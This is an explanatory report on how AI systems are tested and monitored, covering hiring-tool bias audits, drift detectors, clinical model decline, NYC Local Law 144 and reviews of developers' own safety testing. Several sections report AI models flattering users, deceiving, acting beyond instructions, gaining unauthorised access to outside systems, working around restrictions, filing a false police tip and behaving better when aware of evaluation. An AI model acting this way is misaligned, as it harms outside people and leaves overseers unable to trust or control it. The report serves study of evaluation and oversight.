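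The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. An auditor who read the explanations instead of comparing outcomes would have found nothing wrong.

Removing names would not have solved the problem either. The researchers added membership of an alumni group to anonymous résumés, either from a historically Black college or from a mostly white university of similar standing. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Membership could also signal other things, such as a college's prestige. But the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the parts of the models' internal activity associated with race, which they had identified using a separate set of invented candidates.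 This makes race a more likely explanation. The same technique brought the gaps in the four downloadable models below 2.5 points in every setting, though some of the models lost a little general ability.

The experiment shows that a matched-pair test can miss a gap because the prompt is too simple, but not how large the gap would be at a real employer. The realistic prompts generally had no detailed job description, which a real recruiter would almost always provide, and adding one might increase or reduce the gap. The study compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

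The provider of the ranking tool should therefore audit it with the instructions, company details and selection rate that employers will use. If employers can write their own instructions, an audit with the provider's default prompt may test a version of the tool that few of them use.

### False alarms from drift detectors

A drift detector is useful only if people keep responding to its alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five common detectors raise alarms when the data has not changed. He used about 30,000 records with 14 variables from a standard dataset on adults' incomes. For each of 30 simulated days, he drew a batch of records from the same data as the baseline, so any alarm was false. He tried batches of 50 to 500 records and repeated each experiment five times.

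In a separate experiment, he gradually raised the ages in the data over 10 days and calculated the share of days on which each detector raised an alarm. The detectors were the population stability index (PSI), the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a classifier, and least-squares density difference (LSDD). Like MMD, LSDD compares whole records.

| Detector | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Days detected, ages raised by 5 years | Days detected, ages raised by 20 years |
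|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

With batches of 50, the PSI raised a false alarm every day, largely because the batches were so small. Singh divided each variable into 10 groups and used the customary alarm level of 0.2. With a large baseline, chance alone gives a 10-group PSI an average of about 9/*n* for a batch of *n* records. For a batch of 50, that is 0.18, just below the alarm level, so at least one of the 14 variables will almost always exceed it. For a batch of 200, the average is only 0.045. In Singh's experiment, the false alarms stopped completely at batches of 300 or more.

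If an employer receives 200 applications a week and checks them in one batch, a false alarm rate of 1.6 in 30 would mean about three false alarms a year. If it checked them in batches of 50 with the same settings, every check would raise an alarm, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The employer could use larger batches or set its alarm level by simulation.

MMD rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed, but it also never raised one when the ages rose by 20 years, so few false alarms don't make a detector good. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had the best balance, but the experiment suited it because Singh changed a single numerical variable. That test looks at one variable at a time, while MMD has to find the same change among 14. Singh also used MMD's default settings. The ranking might be different if the change affected how variables combine. The study did not cover concept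 drift, which Lafrance and colleagues simulated.

More seriously, the study's full tables contradict what Singh writes about multiple testing. He says the Bonferroni correction, the adjustment for many comparisons also used in the bias audit, substantially reduced false alarms for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, LSDD and MMD. In the tables, the corrected and uncorrected results for these detectors are identical at every batch size. He also gives the corrected threshold for 14 variables as about 0.007, when 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.

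The uncorrected results also look suspiciously low. At a 5% threshold, MMD should raise a false alarm on about 1 day in 20, or 75 of the 1,500 simulated days across all batch sizes, but the table implies only 9. That is close to what the corrected threshold of 0.007 would produce, so Singh may have used that threshold for both sets of results. If so, the table understates how often these three detectors raise false alarms and detect real changes at their usual settings. The PSI results are unaffected because PSI doesn't use this kind of threshold.

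### Making tests more like real use

A test that differs from real use can understate or overstate a problem. Fixed attacks and simple hiring prompts made systems look safer than they were, while small batches made stable data appear to drift. A regulator therefore can't correct for unrealistic tests just by adding a safety margin to every pass mark.

Making a test more realistic is not straightforward either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested models with downloadable weights in scenarios that gave an agent an opportunity to misbehave. Most of the models almost never mentioned being tested. Whether a model recognized the test depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. For the office agent, this suggests that a convincing mailbox with thousands of emails would not help much if no company would ever give the agent that task.

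Testers can also start from real conversations and have the new model rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues checked whether this removes traces of the original model. Even when they replaced the last nine messages, the original model explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in how real the conversation looked. They recommend using conversations from the new model's own family where possible, which is easier for the developer than for an outside tester.

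Sometimes a realistic test would be unethical or dangerous. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range of one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the model had tried to influence simulated people instead of real ones. Testing it on real people would have meant letting it manipulate members of the public. UK AISI's cyber tests with live internet access, described earlier, had a similar problem.

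The system around a model can also change test results. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat service, the service's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. A product built without those instructions would lack this benefit.

A provider testing before release can't know every setting in which customers will use its system, but it can run the same test under several plausible conditions and report how much the results vary. For the ranking tool, the conditions might include different employers, instructions and cut-offs. If the impact ratio stays between 0.92 and 0.96 across 20 such combinations, an employer with a new combination has some reason to trust the result. If the ratio ranges from 0.75 to 1.1, the employer needs to run its own audit.

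## Deployed systems that changed after they were tested

Records from deployed systems can show whether good test results before release predict good performance afterwards. Hospitals have some of the best records, because they store both a model's predictions and what later happened to the patients. Some hospital models became less accurate within months, while others stayed accurate for years.

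### Four hospital systems over two years

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. All four had met their acceptance criteria beforehand, and nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during the study. The four systems made about 1.8 million predictions in total.

Here AUROC measures how well a system ranks patients who go on to have the predicted outcome above those who don't. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, exaggerating the differences between high-risk and low-risk patients.

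| System and what it predicts | AUROC before release | First 6 months | Later | Slope before release | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: a diagnosis, from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

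In the first six months, Systems A and B still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their risk estimates became clearly less accurate. AUROC doesn't measure this accuracy because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every patient's risk estimate would leave AUROC unchanged, but far fewer patients would reach the alert threshold.

The size of the error follows from the usual calibration equation:

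log-odds of real risk = *a* + *b* × log-odds of predicted risk

For System A after the first six months, the slope *b* was 0.71 and the intercept *a* was −0.36. If both values come from the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 80% meant a real risk of about 65%, and a predicted risk of 5% meant about 8%.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to fail before ranking does. That fits Systems A and B best. System D's AUROC fell early and ended up 0.07 lower, the largest drop of the four, while its calibration held up better than the others'. The small fall in System C's AUROC could be due to chance.

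Calibration got worse as more of the models' inputs were missing or late. In Systems A and B, the gaps were mainly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not finished. Changes in the patients' demographics had almost no association with calibration. The equivalent for the ranking tool might be a new application form without a field for employment dates, which would give the tool less information about the same applicants.

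A hospital can count missing inputs immediately but waits two to eight weeks for the diagnoses that System C predicts, so missing data is a simple early warning. It is less clear that missing data caused the decline, because any two things that worsen over the same two years will appear related. Kopanitsa's combined analysis adjusts for a trend over time, but it covers only four systems.

### Models that stayed stable

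Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) found more reassuring results at two German hospitals in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They built models to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury for each hospital, trained them on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

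Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers calculated the net benefit of acting on the models' alerts:

net benefit = *TP*/*N* − (*FP*/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

*N* is the number of predictions, *TP* the number of correct alerts, *FP* the number of false alarms, and *t* the risk at which a doctor would act. If doctors act at a risk of 10%, a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct alert. The net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds of interest. This is plausible, because a calibration error changes a decision only if it moves a patient across the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a doctor would act whether the model estimated a patient's risk at 50% or 60%.

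Several of the researchers work for the vendor, Dedalus HealthCare, and the team replayed stored records instead of following live use. A stored record may include a laboratory result that would have arrived too late for a live prediction, which would hide the problem Kopanitsa found. But in the team's earlier work, the average AUROC was only 0.6 percentage points lower in live use than on past data. The researchers also chose the training and test years partly to deal with mislabelled cases, and a hospital can't leave out difficult years when a model is live.

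Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite a report that the alert rate of another hospital's sepsis model more than doubled during the pandemic, and that the hospital had to shut the model down.

### A warning system for seven hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a warning system that does not need data on patients' outcomes. The researchers used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A model trained on data from 2010 to 2018 predicted which patients would die in hospital within two weeks, and they simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. The warning system compared the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones.

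The monitoring system detected some important changes. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. An upgrade to a third blood test at two other hospitals did not trigger an alarm. A monitor can miss a short crisis if it averages over too long a period. The system found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic with the period before, but a 14-day window picked up a change in April 2020, during the first wave.

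The researchers then updated the model whenever the system raised an alarm. The paper reports that this improved AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged, which is almost certainly a mistake. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have needed a score of 0.56 or less, at best barely better than guessing. The model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups the paper describes, and training on data from several hospitals improved its AUROC by only 0.04 to 0.05. A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure. The study therefore provides some evidence that updating helped, but not of how much.

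Updating also has risks. When Subasri and colleagues trained the model for too long on recent patients, it lost some of what it had learned from earlier ones.

### When inputs change but measured performance does not

An input monitor can detect a change when a performance monitor shows almost none. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, using a research model that looked for 14 conditions in each image. When COVID-19 arrived, a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage spread quickly, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. A detector that used both the images and the model's outputs picked up this shift after a delay, but the model's average AUROC barely changed.

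The change may have been harmless, but there are several ways in which a stable average can also hide harm.

An average score across many conditions can hide changes in individual ones. When Kore and colleagues altered the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

The answers used to score a model can also be unsuitable. In this study, software extracted them from radiologists' reports, using 14 categories that did not include COVID-19. The AUROC could therefore show whether the model still recognised pneumonia, but not whether it could identify COVID-19.

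A hospital that checks a small sample by hand can miss a rise in a model's false alarm rate if the sample keeps the old mix of patients. For example, if the rate is 8% for men and 20% for women, a monthly check of 90 men and 10 women gives an overall rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the real rate rises to 18.8%, but the check still gives 9.2% because its sample is still 90% men.

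The input detector also missed some changes. It raised an alarm when 5% of the images were replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. With samples of 500 images, it missed even large increases in the share of men. Like Rabanser and colleagues, the researchers suggest measuring performance again after an alarm.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a hospital model is that of a sepsis predictor released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a US supplier of health record software. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its failure had less to do with change over time. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review, describes a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues that tested the model independently and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below what earlier reports had suggested. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only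 12% of its positive predictions were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests have produced AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One possible reason for the model's poor performance is that it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion. A hospital could have discovered the problem by running the model on its own patients before switching on the alerts.

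Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adapt using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adapted it. The first version ran silently for comparison. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's validation was reasonably accurate.

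Most alerts would still be false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, mainly because sepsis is rare. The score needed to catch 60% was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a single threshold for all hospitals would work badly. An employer using the ranking tool could have the same problem if the provider chose the cut-off based on other companies' applicants.

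The results also make the model look somewhat better than it is because, on Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. The data come from the period just after installation, which was only two months at one health system, so they are little help in judging how long the performance will last.

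As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original. A mandate to test only new releases would not help patients at the organisations still using the original.

### An update that flattered its users

General-purpose models change more often than hospital models because their providers update them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

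The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then judged it partly by whether users liked it. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, who were not involved here.

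Early use and user feedback made the problem clear within two days of the full release. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add tests for flattery and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

### Faults in the servers

A system can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the servers and software that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

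Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints revealed the problem slowly. The first fault began on 5 August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. The complaints were inconsistent because the faults affected different services at different rates. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

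The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, which would have been hard to detect with a benchmark. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and the fault makes every affected answer wrong. The expected score falls by only 0.64 percentage points, while a score based on 1,000 random questions has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from chance alone.

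A routine change to how the servers shared their work then made the fault much worse. At its peak on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Running the benchmark on the affected servers at the time would have shown a drop of about 13 points. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

The faults also affected some users much more than others. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, and their later messages were likely to go there too. A company with an office agent could therefore get unusually bad service while the provider's averages looked normal. It could protect itself by regularly running some stored invoices through the live service and checking the results.

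### Gaps in the record

These cases can't show how often tested systems fail, because they aren't a random sample. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts after users had noticed something wrong, and a fault that nobody noticed would have produced no report. Kopanitsa left out systems that their owners had retrained or adjusted during the study, so the results may be worse than they would be for well-maintained systems.

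Drift does not count as an adverse event in the US regulator's database of such events, so the performance of an AI medical device can decline for years without appearing there. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 reports about these devices in the database.

Acting on a model's predictions can also distort the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of getting seriously ill. Doctors respond to its alerts and prevent half of the 40 expected cases, so only 20 patients become ill. The model now appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although its estimate was correct before the doctors intervened. If the hospital retrained the model on these results, it might classify such patients as safe and stop raising alerts about them.

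This could explain part of the decline that Kopanitsa measured. Systems A and B, which prompted staff to act, lost the most calibration. But System A's alerts could also have the opposite effect, because they might make doctors more likely to move a patient to intensive care, which is the outcome the system predicts.

To separate these effects, a hospital would need a comparison group, such as wards where the model runs silently, but few studies have one. Wong and colleagues ran the old sepsis model silently beside the new one, which allows a fair comparison of the two models' predictions. However, the new model's alerts could have influenced the care of every patient in the study, so the study can't show what would have happened without them.

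## Cases in which developers' own testing was reviewed or stopped a release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, even though some of its expert testers had doubts. In September 2026, the company cancelled a new model because of results from its own tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

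GPT-6.1 Astra had been expected to improve most on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Deception and overreach do the most damage in that kind of work. An unsupervised office agent could open payment software it was told to leave alone, then report that it hadn't, without anyone noticing.

The case proves that a voluntary test can stop a release. The decision was probably costly, since OpenAI was in a run of launches and had released three other models that month. But one cancellation is weak evidence of how often the tests work. Suppose a company's tests catch only one in ten of the models it should hold back. Over ten such models, the chance of at least one cancellation is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A company with poor tests would therefore probably have a cancellation to point to as well,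 and the models its tests missed would look like ordinary releases.

It also matters where the bar was, because "didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a near miss, while "high levels of deception" sounds like a clear failure. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The best evidence that the tests had worked would be both models' scores on the same tests, compared with a threshold that OpenAI had set before seeing the results.

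### Risks before release

A model whose release is cancelled still poses a risk if the company's own staff can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides its safeguards into three stages: research, use inside the company, and release to the public. It puts alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, at the second stage. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

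The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI trains models at the research stage in environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

Over the summer, an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during an internal test of its hacking abilities, which gave the company a recent reason for such rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, refers to an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber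 Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards.

A release gate would not have prevented this incident, because OpenAI was still testing the model. The same is true of any rule that first applies when a company puts a model on the market.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. The 186-page August 2026 report covers, among other risks, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

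Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives three main reasons for the low rating. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they could not do much harm unnoticed. Severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, given how Anthropic trained and tested them. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

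The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops working as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, a 1% chance that such a model could act on them covertly, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to act covertly, the risk rises to 2.5%, even though the training and safeguards are no worse.

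Limits on capability are also getting harder to demonstrate. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR would have needed harder tasks to set an upper bound on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of past trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. These tasks did not measure covert action, but tests of covert action also cannot show a limit unless the model fails them.

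### What the withheld material changed

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the August report. After seeing those examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows that the public and private versions also differed in the section on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The public version said that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from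 it how close the figure was to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In both cases the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. Two examples from one company don't establish a general pattern, but they are a reason not to substitute a developer's public report for outside review.

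In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

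The conclusion was probably right, but METR would probably have disagreed with it on the report's evidence alone. METR agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released Opus 4.6 in February.

METR (2026) raised another concern about Opus 4.6 in its March review of Anthropic's report on whether the model might sabotage its users or developers. METR worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the company's alignment results.

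METR's reviews of the February and August reports each came out two to three months after the report they covered. Reviews this late can improve the next assessment, but they can't block a release. METR did test Mythos 5 before its release, but with much less information.

### Tests that affected real people

Anthropic and UK AISI have both had tests that caused problems outside the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. They also lacked their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in these tests. A test that removes a model's safeguards therefore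 needs stronger isolation than ordinary use.

Anthropic's first search missed one of the cases. It used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, it discovered that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

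The configuration mistake was only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the problem to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its July tests, described earlier. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). UK AISI counted 10 such runs out of 122, so apparently only one of the 79 runs with other models involved such actions. METR's pre-release test of Mythos 5 could easily have missed this behaviour because it measured performance on software tasks.

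Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two competing explanations are improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. If the models behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

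On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

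Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects outsiders but makes tests of web agents less realistic.

### Access, independence and publication

METR's reviews of developers' tests varied in what reviewers could see, whether they were free to criticise, and how much of the evidence became public. All three affect how far outsiders can trust a developer's test.

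Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but not whether the report had left something out. For the November review of automated research, METR also received extensive non-public data. METR had some of this access earlier, when Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

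Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them, so a dispute at OpenAI is relevant here. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

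The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public record doesn't show who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control confidential information, and some employees may break reasonable rules. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, staff who believe that misjudging a conversation with an evaluator could get them fired will probably volunteer less information. The evaluator would then hear mainly what the company had approved. Clear written rules on what staff may share would protect both sides.

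Independence is harder to measure. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor wording changes and improved some of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions. The review was critical, which is some evidence that METR was not just trying to please the company. However, a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may soften a draft before the company sees it.

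Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the standards for financial auditors. These seem fair objections to treating METR as a regulator, since a regulator would need powers that don't depend on the company's consent. They are weaker objections to METR's findings, several of which were unwelcome to Anthropic.

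Even with good access, a reviewer may be unable to publish its key evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. But readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

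The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore at least know how much is missing, unlike with the US government's voluntary tests, whose results are not public.

Painter (2026) told senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have been observed to do. Much of that information comes from companies that chose to release it. To learn how often a developer's tests had failed to stop a bad release, a legislator would need records of the releases that went ahead as well as the one that OpenAI cancelled.

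## New York City's compulsory bias audits

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial software. Researchers have since studied which employers published audits and what the audits contained. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, has examined how the city enforced the law.

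### What the law requires

The law covers jobs based at least partly at an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies in the city. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law applies only when a tool assesses people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. A company can therefore use unaudited software to search a CV database and choose whom to invite to apply.

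The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rule, it does so if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the ranking tool. One gives its score a weight of 40%, and a skills test and an interview 30% each, so the law covers this employer. The other gives all three equal weight, so it needs no audit.

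The duty falls on the employer, not the tool's vendor. Wright and colleagues explain that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over developers based elsewhere. A vendor may still commission an audit for its customers to use. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the vendor or employer. But the city does not approve auditors, so the vendor or employer can pick its own.

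The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, including the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. A general notice on its website is enough. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

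Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, according to ADP TotalSource (2026). The fines can accumulate daily, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They add that the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation.

Local Law 144 requires a bias audit before an employer uses a tool, but it sets no pass mark. If an audit shows that women advance half as often as men, the employer can publish that result and keep using the tool. DCWP notes that employers must still obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's laws.

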